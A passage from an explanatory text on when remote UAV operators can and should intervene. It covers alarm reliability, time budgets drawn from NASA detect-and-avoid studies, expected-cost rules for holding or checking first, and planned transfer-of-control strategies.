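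For the same reason, applying their reliability figures directly to a real aircraft is risky. Wickens and colleagues put the threshold for a useful alarm at about 70% reliability. The mast monitor is right on 96% of legs, well above that threshold. But a monitor that never warned would be right on 99% of legs and would be useless. A buyer comparing monitors should ask for the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and how often the fault occurs.

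People can also make too little use of a good aid. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's judgements, but they note that people with an aid fell well short of the best possible performance in recent studies. McCarley (2020) tested an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a d′ of 3, close to that of the mast monitor. People working with it combined the information less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

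### What a confidence score means

Some systems attach a confidence score to each warning, such as "position fault, 80%". The score is calibrated if it matches how often warnings with that score turn out to be real. Of 200 warnings marked 80%, about 160 should be real. If only 110 are, the system is overconfident. An operator can't tell this from one flight, so someone has to compare many past scores with the outcomes.

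A score that is calibrated in testing can still be badly wrong in use. Suppose engineers test a monitor on recordings in which half of the legs have a fault, and its 80% scores prove correct 80% of the time. On real legs, where 1% have a fault, the same evidence would mean only about a 4% chance of a fault. The monitor would still give a score of 80%, because it was calibrated to the fault rate in the test.

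Camera software can also give high scores to wrong answers in unfamiliar scenes, partly because many image classifiers divide their confidence among a fixed set of labels. If the only labels are "person" and "background", the software has to classify a person-shaped rock as one or the other, and it may give "person" a high score. The operator can't tell from that score that the software has never processed a similar rock.

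*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) cites work by Manzini and Murphy on search-and-rescue software that finds missing people in drone images. Their models did as well as the best available on standard test images, but in the field they mistook tree limbs and rocks for people and failed to find victims.

Showing operators a better number may not be enough either. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, describes experiments in which people got advice from an aid as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words. The advice helped, but the thesis reports that people used it very inefficiently in every format. In another of its studies, people did about as well with plain yes-or-no advice as with graded judgements.

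### Graded alerts

A graded alert has several levels, so the operator can respond to a weak sign without treating it as an emergency. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes such an alert for drones that film zebras, giraffes and wild horses. If the drone comes too close, the animals raise their heads more often and may eventually run. One person can't easily fly the drone and watch every animal, so software counts the raised heads.

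The software calculates the share of detected animals that have their heads up. The display compares that share with a threshold the operator sets.

| Share of animals with heads up | Alert |
|---|---|
| Below half of the threshold | Green |
| From half of the threshold up to the threshold | Yellow, no sound |
| Above the threshold | Red, with one chime |
| Above the threshold for more than 10 seconds | Flashing prompt |

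Suppose the software detects seven zebras and three have their heads up, a share of 0.43. With the threshold at 0.3, the value Kline and colleagues used in their tests, the operator gets a red alert. A threshold of about 0.5 is better for herds near research stations, which are used to people, and the same share would then produce a yellow alert. For animals that rarely meet people, Kline and colleagues suggest about 0.2. By setting the threshold, the operator is in effect supplying the base rate, because how worrying raised heads are depends on how often that herd normally raises them.

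To limit false alarms, the system also waits until the share has been above the threshold for three video frames in a row, which takes a tenth of a second. This filters out brief flickers, but it won't help if poor light makes the software misclassify the same animal for a minute, because consecutive frames from one camera are not independent checks.

The software leaves out any animal it classifies with less than 50% confidence, and if it leaves out every animal, it notifies the operator that its performance has degraded. This is sensible, but the operator gets no notice when only some animals are left out, even if they are most of the herd. If the software can classify only three animals in a herd of eight, one raised head is enough to turn the alert red at a threshold of 0.3.

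Kline and colleagues tested the system on recordings of seven missions. The animals ran in four of them, and the software detected raised heads 22 to 91 seconds beforehand, 51 seconds on average. By simulating an operator who responded within five seconds, they projected that 82.8% of the video frames would be usable, against 71.9% with manual flying. They acknowledge that recordings can't show whether backing away would have kept the animals calm, and no operator used the system live. They also don't report a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much a pilot would come to trust the red light.

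Evidence is mixed on whether extra alert levels help. Wickens and Colcombe mention earlier work in which graded alerts improved performance on the task the alarm supported. In their own experiments, adding a "maybe" level to a simple alert made it no better overall. In the first experiment, the added level sped up pilots' responses when the tracking task was easy and slowed them when it was hard. Colcombe found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by extra false alarms.

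Designers can also reduce the number of alerts an operator has to check. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that sends several drones to look for incidents. The system can find the incident in most missions and still leave the operator with dozens of images to inspect. The paper suggests ranking the reports, combining neighbouring images into one report and letting the operator adjust the threshold. These ideas are reasonable, but no operators took part in the paper's tests.

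### When the machine asks for help

A UAV or robot can also stop and ask a person to decide. Such a request is a warning that the machine may be unable to continue, and it can be wrong like any other warning: the machine may ask when it doesn't need help, or fail to ask when it does. The search drones in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* need the operator's approval for each suspected target. The software uses a low and a high confidence threshold to balance false alarms against missed people.

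In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested what people do when such a request comes with conflicting information. Their 33 participants watched videos of a self-driving ground vehicle on a delivery mission. A UAV flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle, and its camera view appeared in a corner of the screen.

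At a narrow passage, the vehicle stopped and prompted the participant to take over or let it continue by itself. The screen also showed a still image the UAV had taken when it passed the spot. In every trial analysed, the vehicle's own camera showed a clear path. In half of them the UAV image also showed a clear path, and in the other half it showed a truck or fallen logs blocking the way.

Participants took over in 31.8% of trials with conflicting views and 7.6% of trials with matching views. They let the vehicle continue about two-thirds of the time even when the UAV image showed an obstacle. Decisions took 3.6 seconds on average, and conflicting views did not make them significantly longer.

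Trusting the vehicle's camera made sense because its picture was live, while the UAV's was several seconds old. A truck can drive away in that time, but fallen logs would not be stacked again, and several participants found that scenario unrealistic. A disagreement about logs therefore suggests that one of the two views was wrong. The operator needs to know how old each picture is to tell these cases apart, but several participants were unsure when the UAV image had been taken. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference on the screen.

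Despite the UAV's mistakes, 24 of the 27 participants whose answers were categorized preferred to keep the UAV view, mostly because it helped them plan ahead. One participant wrote that it helped to identify possible obstructions but not to decide whether to intervene.

Participants also rated the system less reliable when it asked for help than when it made every decision itself (4.7 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale), although the situations were the same. Andersson and Othman suggest people may have taken the request as a sign of weakness. Another possible reason is that the videos with requests ended at the decision, so participants never saw the vehicle get through safely.

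In the experiment's analysed trials, the UAV image's only error was showing an obstacle that was not there, so we can't tell from the results what people do when a UAV misses a real one. An error in the videos also made the still image appear four to seven seconds before the request in three of the four types of trial. Participants could therefore start deciding early, which may be why conflict did not slow them down. The simulator had no manual driving, so taking over required only a key press. Operators who had to steer the vehicle might take over less often.

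## Whether there is time for a person to help

An operator can believe a warning and choose the right response but still act too late. The time budget compares the time left before help becomes useless with the time a person needs to give it.

Before an intervention takes effect, the operator has to notice the warning, work out what is wrong, choose a response and enter a command. The command then has to travel over the radio link, and the aircraft takes a few more seconds to turn, climb or stop. NASA (2016) uses a longer timeline for remote pilots avoiding other traffic, because they normally tell air traffic control what they intend and get approval before entering a command, and may then have to correct it.

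### Forty seconds to the mast

When the position warning appears on the flight towards the mast, the UAV is 480 metres from the mast and flying at 12 metres per second. At that speed it would reach the mast in 480 ÷ 12 = 40 seconds. The times below are assumptions.

| Step | Time | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 3 s | The operator is busy, or has stopped trusting the alarm |
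| Understand it | 12 s | The operator hasn't been following the flight, or the readings are on several pages |
| Choose a response | 5 s | Several responses look reasonable |
| Enter the command | 4 s | The operator has to select the aircraft or find a menu first |
| Link delay | 1 s | The signal is weak |
| Aircraft response | 5 s | The aircraft is slow to turn or climb |
| Total | 30 s | |

The operator has 10 seconds to spare, so an eight-second look at the camera view just fits. (Whether the check is worth eight seconds depends on what it could change, which is part of choosing between acting and waiting.)

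The warning is about the aircraft's position, so the 480 metres may be wrong and the two seconds left after the check may not be enough. At 12 metres per second, the aircraft covers 24 metres in two seconds. If it is more than 24 metres closer to the mast than the map shows, an operator who checks the camera first will be too late. An operator who skips the check will still be in time if the error is no more than 120 metres.

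At 20 metres per second, the UAV covers the same distance in 24 seconds. Even without the camera check, the operator's command would take effect six seconds after the aircraft reached the mast, so the aircraft must act alone.

The same sum gives a speed limit. A person can help only if

distance ÷ speed ≥ time needed

If the warning comes 480 metres from the mast and the operator needs 30 seconds, the UAV can fly at up to 16 metres per second. The camera check lowers this limit to about 12.6 metres per second. A mission planner can therefore give the operator enough time by lowering the speed near obstacles. An earlier warning would also work, but at 20 metres per second it would have to come at least 600 metres from the mast.

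### Times measured with remote pilots

The best measurements of operator response come from NASA's work on detect-and-avoid systems, which track other aircraft and alert the pilot to a possible conflict. Their displays are a remote pilot's main source of information for avoiding traffic (Fern, 2016, *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*).

NASA's systems give a yellow alert when the pilot should manoeuvre but has time to contact air traffic control first, and a red alert when the pilot should manoeuvre immediately. Coloured bands on the display mark headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict. The pilot tries to stay "well clear" of the other aircraft, which in one version means at least 2,200 feet apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically. The time available to the pilot therefore ends when the aircraft lose this separation, before they could collide.

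Three experiments used this kind of system with active-duty military UAV pilots. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues, 2020), 12 pilots each flew one simulated aircraft. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues), 15 pilots supervised one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate runs. In NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020), seven pilots each controlled a real UAV with a 22-foot wingspan while other real aircraft approached it.

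| Experiment | Aircraft per pilot | Average response to yellow alert | Average response to red alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues, simulator, 12 pilots | 1 | about 12.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Monk and colleagues, simulator, 15 pilots | 1 | 15.7 s | 8.6 s |
| Same simulator and pilots | 3 | 19.9 s | 10.1 s |
| Same simulator and pilots | 5 | 19.2 s | 11.2 s |
| NASA, real flight, 7 pilots | 1 | 13.3 s | 8.0 s |

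The reports call this measure "aircraft response time", but it is the time from the alert to the pilot's first command. It includes the first four steps of the mast budget and any time spent on the radio, but not the link delay or the aircraft's own response.

Those four steps take 24 seconds in the mast case, longer than any average in the table. That seems reasonable, because with the coloured bands the pilots mostly had to decide which way to turn and how far. An operator who gets a position warning must first find out which reading is wrong.

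An operator who responds quickly can still run out of time if the aircraft is slow to carry out the chosen maneuver. In the 12-pilot simulation, pilots stayed well clear in 99% of 184 conflicts. Both failures came from one pilot who tried to change altitude without turning. The simulated aircraft could climb or descend at only 500 feet per minute, so a 450-foot change would take 54 seconds.

Earlier simulations assumed that the aircraft reached its full turn rate instantly, but in the flight test it generally took four to six seconds. It then turned at about 5.5 degrees per second instead of the planned 7. The communication delay depended on the command as well as the radio. The command to leave the route and turn took an average of 1.86 seconds to reach the aircraft, while the command to rejoin the route took 0.89 seconds.

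The hardest encounters in the flight test were with fast aircraft approaching head-on. The first alert was red and came about 29 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. On average, the pilot took 8 seconds to send a command, the link took about 2, and the aircraft needed about 5 more to reach its full turn rate. That left about 14 seconds for the turn to take effect. The pilots stayed well clear every time, but the 8-second average comes from only five encounters. In the closest one, a pilot lost time by clicking the wrong button, and the two aircraft passed 2,577 feet apart.

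Pilots in the flight test took 13.3 seconds to answer yellow alerts, while pilots in a simulation of the same encounters took 9.4 seconds. NASA points out that the yellow alerts lasted longer in the flight test and that more pilots were sharing the radio frequency, so the slower responses don't necessarily mean the pilots did worse. They also got approval from air traffic control before 70% of their manoeuvres, compared with 36% in the simulation, so they seem to have used some of the extra time to coordinate.

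A planner shouldn't base a time budget on these averages, because many responses take longer. The slowest response to a yellow alert in the flight test took 20 seconds. In the mast case, an operator who needed 22 seconds instead of 12 to understand the warning would use up all the spare time before making the camera check.

The time available also depends on how far away the sensor can detect another aircraft. Some camera and radar systems small enough for a light UAV can track one reliably only within about one nautical mile. Monk and colleagues say this is too close for an operator to detect the conflict, decide what to do and act. In the fast head-on encounters, the two aircraft closed at about 234 knots, which covers a nautical mile in about 15 seconds. The UAV took about that long on average to reach its full turn rate after an alert.

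NASA recommended a range of at least 2.5 nautical miles, which gives 38 seconds at the same closing speed. The flight-test UAV carried a prototype radar meant for small aircraft, but its range was too short, so NASA simulated a longer-range one by using the positions other aircraft broadcast and hiding any beyond the chosen range.

### When the operator's attention is elsewhere

In the simulation with up to five aircraft, pilots took only about two or three seconds longer to respond to a single conflict when they first had to switch to the aircraft involved.

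Two conflicts at once were much harder. Pilots usually dealt first with the aircraft they had selected, and took about 17 seconds to send it a command. The other aircraft got its first command after about 30 seconds, twice as long as when it had the only conflict. The pilot sometimes did not know about the second conflict until the alert turned red and sounded again. (How such queues grow is a question for the supervision of several aircraft.)

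These pilots were also expecting conflicts, because Monk and colleagues gave them six in each 40-minute run, right after a practice run in which they had to resolve several more. On a real flight, an operator might watch for hours without seeing one. Pilots in the 12-person study insisted that their results were "as good as it gets". They expected responses to be slower in real operations because of fading vigilance on long shifts, link delay and a busier radio, but the experiment did not test this.

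Noticing and understanding a problem are the steps most likely to take longer after hours of quiet monitoring. The operator has to look back at the right screen, then work out what has changed. Choosing a response may also take longer if the operator hasn't practised it recently. The delays from the link and the aircraft don't depend on how alert the operator is.

Even on a short flight, an operator who distrusts the monitor can take longer to notice a warning. If the operator in the mast case took 16 seconds, as busy pilots who expected false alarms did in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, the total would rise from 30 to 43 seconds and the help would come too late. Those pilots had a different task, so 16 seconds is only a rough guide, but frequent false alarms could slow an operator enough to use up the time that early warnings provide.

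A short decision time in an experiment can also be misleading. Andersson and Othman's participants decided in 3.6 seconds, but the vehicle had already stopped. An operator who has to diagnose a fault on a moving aircraft needs more time.

### Explanations that take too long to read

Understanding is the longest step in the mast budget, and a display can easily make it longer. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports a study of how much a group of search drones should explain about what they are doing. For example, a drone might fly lower and slower because its software has detected mist, or start following what it has classified as a person.

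Seventy-eight online workers with no drone expertise each watched one of five recordings of simulated missions, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each recording was about 90 seconds long. It froze after a drone had explained its behaviour, and the viewers described what they thought was happening.

The workers' most common complaint was that things happened too fast. The experts had trouble too. One said, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone."

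When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of workers followed both if the display showed a short message beside each drone, such as the event and the drone's response, compared with 48% if it showed detailed explanations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 78 people were spread over five recordings, about 16 per recording, so the difference is only two or three people. But the same problem had appeared in an earlier exercise, where 83% of students could not understand or check all the events that occurred together.

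Shorter messages save reading time, but the operator still has to catch mistakes. In one recording, a drone wrongly reported a person on the ground, and five of the seven experts believed the report. When two drones reported events, most workers looked at video from at least one, but only about 20% looked at both. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. But every recording included some explanation, so the study can't show how many mistakes people would have caught without one.

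They recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information and leaving out operational details when several events happen together. The display should put uncertain or dangerous actions first and make it easy to check the video. For the mast warning, the four could be "position uncertain", "mast ahead", the seconds remaining and a suggested response, shown next to the camera picture.

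Showing the operator how many seconds remain may be especially useful. In the 12-pilot simulation, pilots could not immediately tell from a yellow alert how long they had before it turned red, and Monk and colleagues think this may have made them hurry even when the other aircraft was slow. An operator who can see that 40 seconds remain can decide to use eight of them for a check.

A display can also save time on entering commands. Pilots in the simulation with several aircraft wanted the screen to switch automatically to whichever aircraft had a conflict. They also wanted the system to fill in a recommended manoeuvre for severe conflicts, so they would only have to approve it. In the mast case at 20 metres per second, changes like these would have to save at least six seconds for the operator to be able to help.

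The swarm study doesn't show how many seconds a better display would save, because the experts watched recordings and couldn't control the drones. In the recording where a drone failed to return home, a flashing controller icon and the words "Needs Manual control" appeared. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over, but actually doing it would have required more time than saying so.

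### Making the choice before the flight

If the operator needs more time than the situation allows, they have to make the choice before the flight and store it as a contingency action. For a UAV approaching the mast at 20 metres per second, the operator might set it to climb above the mast if the position monitor gives a warning within 600 metres of the mast. The operator still decides what the UAV does and when, but has hours to think about it instead of 24 seconds.

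The stored action has to be one the UAV can repeat without compromising the mission. With the monitor from the earlier example, the UAV would climb on about 5% of legs of this kind, and four out of five of those climbs would be unnecessary.

A pre-set automatic action can also give the operator more time to decide, instead of settling the matter itself. If the UAV could slow from 20 to 12 metres per second within a few seconds of the warning, it would reach the mast roughly 15 seconds later. The operator would then have nearly 39 seconds, which is enough for the 30-second response but at best barely enough for the camera check as well.

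Some faults leave no time for a person to help. The police quadcopter in Nottinghamshire began to spin about nine seconds after its first warning. In NASA's experiments, pilots needed eight seconds or more on average to send a first command, even with a display that showed them where to turn. About 70% of the pilots in the simulation with several aircraft said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat required immediate action.

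While the link is lost, the operator cannot help no matter how much time there is, because no command gets through. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) review how UAVs handle this and other failures in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*. They add that even with a working link, an operator may be unable to help in time if they have outdated information about the situation or are too busy to compare the options.

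UAVs today typically rely on predefined responses to foreseeable problems such as a lost link, engine failure, low fuel or approaching traffic. After losing the link, an aircraft might climb to regain the signal or fly back to the last waypoint where it had one. A fixed-wing UAV whose engine fails might glide to an airfield or a suitable field within reach.

Each of these responses can be wrong in some places. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a plan for deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which a drone in trouble returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to protect people and turbines. A drone carrying aid to a disaster area can't use the same last resort, because there may be no known safe place for it to crash. A lost-link manoeuvre can also surprise other pilots nearby. The operator knows that the aircraft will climb, but those pilots may not even know that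 it has lost its link.

Conditions can also change after the operator has made the choice. Before the power-line flight, the operator told the UAV to climb and return home if the link dropped. If rescue helicopters then arrive at a road accident under the return route, the stored action could send the UAV towards them.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the pre-defined responses deal with the immediate problem but don't replan the mission. An aircraft may be programmed to leave closed airspace, for example, but unable to decide whether to skip one delivery and complete the rest. They want onboard software to generate alternative plans and rank them by how many goals each would achieve and how many landing sites would stay within reach. They base this proposal on a review of earlier work and have not yet tested the complete system in flight.

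Until aircraft can do this reliably, the operator has to keep the stored actions up to date while the link still works. On the power-line flight, that means changing the return route as soon as the helicopters appear, even though the UAV is flying normally and no alarm has sounded.

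## Choosing to intervene, wait or leave the aircraft alone

An operator who believes a warning and has time to act may still do better to leave the aircraft alone. Holding position or flying home uses battery and can end the mission, and four out of five warnings on the flight towards the mast are false. The operator has to weigh the drawbacks of intervening against the damage a real fault could do.

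### The expected-cost rule

The expected cost of an option is what it would cost on average if the operator met the same evidence many times and always chose that option. Working it out takes four quantities:

- p is the chance that there is a fault, given everything the operator knows.
- q is the chance that intervening prevents the loss if there is a fault.
- L is the loss if a fault runs its course.
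- C is the cost of intervening, which the operator pays whether or not there is a fault.

If the operator leaves the aircraft alone, the loss follows whenever there is a fault:

cost of leaving alone = p × L

An operator who intervenes pays C for certain, and still suffers the loss if the fault is real and the intervention fails:

cost of intervening = C + p × (1 − q) × L

Intervening is cheaper when C + p × (1 − q) × L is less than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − q) × L from both sides gives the rule. Intervene when

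p × q × L > C

The left side is the loss that intervening is expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by q × L gives the smallest chance of a fault that justifies intervening, C ÷ (q × L). If C is 5 for holding position, L is 100 for a crash and a hold works nine times in ten, the operator should hold when the chance of a fault is above 5 ÷ 90, or 5.6%. For a cheap aircraft over an empty field, where L might be only 20, the chance would have to be above 28%.

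*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) applies a similar comparison to search drones. If inspecting an object takes only a two-minute detour, the drone does it without approval. If the estimated benefit doesn't justify the detour, the drone stores the image and its location in a queue, where a person or the planning software can approve the inspection and assign it to any free drone. A queue wouldn't work for urgent decisions, such as what to do when an aircraft is approaching a mast.

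### The cost of acting now and the cost of checking first

For the mast, we assume C = 5, L = 100 and q = 0.9. We already calculated a 19.3% chance that the warning is true, using Bayes' rule.

- Leaving the aircraft alone costs 0.193 × 100 = 19.3.
- Holding now costs 5 + 0.193 × 0.1 × 100 = 6.9.

Between these two, the operator should clearly hold, even though most of the holds will turn out to be unnecessary.

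The operator could also spend eight seconds checking the camera view and hold only if it suggests a fault. This avoids many unnecessary holds, but a later command is less likely to work. The check reduces the position error the operator can allow for from 120 metres to 24 metres. If the error is between 24 and 120 metres in one in ten real faults, q drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

Out of 1,000 warnings, about 193 are real. The camera check is right 90% of the time, so the picture points to a fault in 174 of the real cases and 81 of the false ones. The operator therefore holds 255 times instead of 1,000. In the other 19 real cases the picture looks normal and the operator lets the aircraft fly on. With q at 0.8, the average cost per warning has three parts:

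- Holds cost 0.255 × 5 = 1.27.
- Late holds that fail cost 0.174 × 0.2 × 100 = 3.48.
- Faults that the picture did not reveal cost 0.0193 × 100 = 1.93.

The total is about 6.7, slightly less than the total for holding now. If q falls to 0.7, the late holds that fail contribute 5.22 and the total rises to 8.4. The two choices break even when q is about 0.79, so waiting is better only while a late intervention is likely enough to work.

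| Choice | Holds per 1,000 warnings | Collisions per 1,000 warnings | Average cost per warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 193 | 19.3 |
| Hold now | 1,000 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Check first, late hold works 80% of the time | 255 | 54 | 6.7 |
| Check first, late hold works 70% of the time | 255 | 72 | 8.4 |

When q is 0.8, checking first has a lower average penalty by a fraction of a point because it avoids 745 holds, but it nearly triples the number of collisions. If the penalty for a collision were 110 instead of 100, holding now would have the lower average. An operator who isn't sure how bad a collision would be has little reason to risk checking first.

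A check is also useful only if its result could change what the operator does. Here it could, because a normal picture lowers the chance of a fault to 2.6%, which is too low to justify a hold. Near the source of satellite interference, where a warning is true about 73% of the time, a normal picture would still leave a 23% chance of a fault. The operator should hold there whatever the picture looks like, so the eight-second check would not help. Waiting eight seconds without looking at anything and then holding is worse still, with an expected loss of 5 + 0.193 × 0.2 × 100, or 8.9.

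### What the rule leaves out

So far C covers only the routine price of intervening, such as battery and delay. An intervention can also do harm of its own. Holding position depends on the same position estimate that the monitor has just questioned, so the aircraft may drift towards an obstacle while the map shows it standing still. Adding this expected harm to the right side gives

p × q × L > C + expected harm from intervening

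In the mast case, the left side is 17.4 and C is 5, so holding is still better than leaving the aircraft alone if the expected harm from holding is below 12.4. That is equivalent to about a 12% chance that holding causes a crash that would not otherwise have happened.

The harm from an intervention depends on what the person does with the controls. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) simulates several kinds of supervisor who temporarily take over a UAV. One turns away from the nearest aircraft and ignores the destination, as a cautious remote pilot might. Another flies straight ahead regardless of traffic, and a third represents a malicious person who has gained control. Only the cautious pilot is trying to prevent a collision, and even those turns slow the mission.

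Taking control doesn't remove every source of error. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a similar choice for people who supervise AI coding agents. In its example, an agent fails to read a file because it uses the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. The supervisor can take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully or let it continue. Even if the supervisor takes control, the AI's suggestions still enter the work, so mistakes remain possible. Similarly, a UAV operator who takes control after a sensor failure may still see the bad reading on the instruments.

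The rule also assumes that a person, rather than an automatic system, should respond. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected values to compare the two at detecting a failure. The comparison requires each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the benefit or harm from right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur.

Suppose the mast monitor, which misses 5% of faults and raises a false alarm on 4% of healthy legs, could order a hold by itself. The alternative is a ground observer who misses 30% of faults but raises a false alarm on only 0.5% of healthy legs. A missed fault counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 5. A detected fault counts as a loss of 15, because the hold itself carries a loss and one hold in ten fails. If 1% of legs have faults, the expected loss per leg is 0.39 with the monitor and 0.43 with the observer. If faults are half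 as common, it is 0.30 with the monitor and 0.23 with the observer. The observer does better when faults are rarer because false alarms then make up most of the monitor's expected loss.

Choosing whether to intervene also requires putting a delayed inspection and an injured bystander on the same scale. Few operators could say what L is, but they can sometimes infer it from the lowest chance of a fault at which they would hold. If holds work nine times in ten, an operator who would hold at a 10% chance of a fault, but not below it, is treating a crash as about 11 times as bad as a hold. An operator who thinks a crash is far worse than that should hold on weaker evidence.

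### Six professionals and a silent aircraft

The mast case has a known fault rate and a tested monitor, but Dekker and Woods gave experienced people a problem with neither. Their experiment was part of a NASA-funded series on "free flight", a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, with air traffic controllers stepping in only for exceptions. Nobody had built such a system, so Dekker and Woods prepared mock handbook pages and radar pictures and asked people to work through emergencies under the new rules.

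The participants were four working controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher with 10 years and a pilot with 32. In the emergency, two streams of traffic crossed and one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had failed too, so nobody knew how high it was. It might continue to its airline's home base or land at the nearest suitable airport. The participants disagreed about which was more likely, although procedures for radio failure already existed. One suggested asking the airline whether engine data showed a climb, and another objected that this would take too much coordination.

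They then discussed what to do, starting with the deepest intervention.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | A "mad scramble" for the controllers, and perhaps twice the spacing necessary |
| Leave the aircraft free, but have each crew announce every manoeuvre first | Too many messages for a controller who is already busy |
| Take control of only the aircraft at the front of the stream | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do, and mixing the two kinds of control could make things worse |
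| Warn the incoming crews about the silent aircraft | The controllers couldn't tell them where it was going |

At the end, one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another argued that the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. That may have been optimistic, since the failure could also have affected the silent aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment.

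The group did not agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how much freedom to take from each. Dekker and Woods found that these choices depend on one another. A controller who acts early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to control many of them. This adds work, delays traffic and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. By waiting, the controller learns which aircraft are affected, but then has time to give detailed orders to only a few of them. Sessions with turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure showed the same pattern.

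Dekker and Woods call this a double bind because intervention is hard to justify early and hard to carry out late. In terms of the rule, p is low at first, and C is high because so many aircraft are involved. By the time p is high, q has fallen. Intervening early also destroys the evidence of whether it was necessary, which makes it hard to learn from.

An alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. If it is too low, the alarm sounds before the evidence means much, and if it is too high, the person takes over when the situation is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods also object that the system then has only two modes, fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it. A controller who can see what is wrong with the machine's solution can correct it only by taking over.

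The proposed remedy is for the machine to keep reporting how much effort it needs. On the power-line flight, the display might show the autopilot using 40% of its available bank angle, then 60%, then 85%, and the operator could move the route away from the wires before the autopilot reaches its limit. The operator would see the evidence build up early enough for a small intervention to work. In another session, controllers found it easier to tell all aircraft which area to avoid than to tell each one where to go. A UAV operator could do much the same by drawing a no-fly area on the map.

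This should help with problems that develop gradually, but would have done little for the police quadcopter whose motor arm folded in flight. Constant reports could also become another distraction. Dekker and Woods neither built nor tested such a machine.

Dekker and Woods's experiment is a limited guide to flying UAVs. The participants were managing air traffic and had to decide how broadly to intervene, which an operator with one aircraft doesn't. The radar pictures were static and there was no hard time limit, because Dekker and Woods wanted people to explore as many possibilities as they could. No participant intervened too late, so the evidence for the late half of the double bind comes from their discussion and from earlier research. Six people arguing may also find more objections to every option than one operator would alone. Dekker and Woods say that training can't remove the dilemma,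 but their participants had only just learned the rules, so this remains untested.

The early half of this dilemma probably applies better to UAVs, because an operator who ends a mission on weak evidence also has to explain why to a customer or a commander. But the dilemma is much less severe when the operator has even rough figures. In the mast case, the expected loss from holding now is about a third of that from leaving the aircraft alone, and p could be wrong by a factor of three without changing that choice.

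### Planning who decides, and for how long

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proposes planning a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence that sets out who gets to decide, how long they have and who decides next if they don't answer. Some of the difficulty in choosing whether to intervene comes from treating the choice as a single event, in which either the person or the machine decides.

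A strategy is written as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the software agent, and D is an action that allows more time for the decision. H(5)A means the software asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides by itself if none comes.

For the UAV that approaches the mast at 20 metres per second, a designer could write D H(30) A, with the time in seconds. The aircraft slows to 12 metres per second, gives the operator up to 30 seconds and then climbs by itself if no command has arrived. Slowing down leaves nearly 39 seconds before the aircraft reaches the mast, so the climb would start about nine seconds away from it. An operator who takes the usual 25 seconds to get a command to the aircraft would be in time, but adding the eight-second camera check would bring the total to 33 seconds and miss the limit.

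The idea came from software assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California used in their office in 2000. Each assistant, called Friday, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. The hardest thing to decide was whether a user would make it to a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but didn't always answer the assistant's questions.

In the first version, a Friday that had learned to ask its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the software decided on its own. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

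Scerri and colleagues replaced this with a calculation that compares whole strategies. The value of a decision at any moment is its expected quality minus a penalty for the wait. The calculation multiplies that value by the probability that the person answers at that moment, then adds up the results for all moments. It also includes a penalty for any action taken to gain time.

The software should take a decision back from the operator when the expected loss from waiting longer is greater than the advantage of having the operator decide. Suppose an operator's choice of landing site is worth 20 points more than the software's. If the battery is running down and further waiting is expected to lose 25 points, the software should choose. If waiting loses little and the operator is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, it can be right to keep waiting indefinitely.

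Similarly, giving a person more time to answer is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes. It helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because someone who almost never answers won't use the extra time and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it.

The calculated values for two kinds of meeting show how much the best strategy can vary.

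| Strategy | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask, then software decides | 41.9 | 14.6 |
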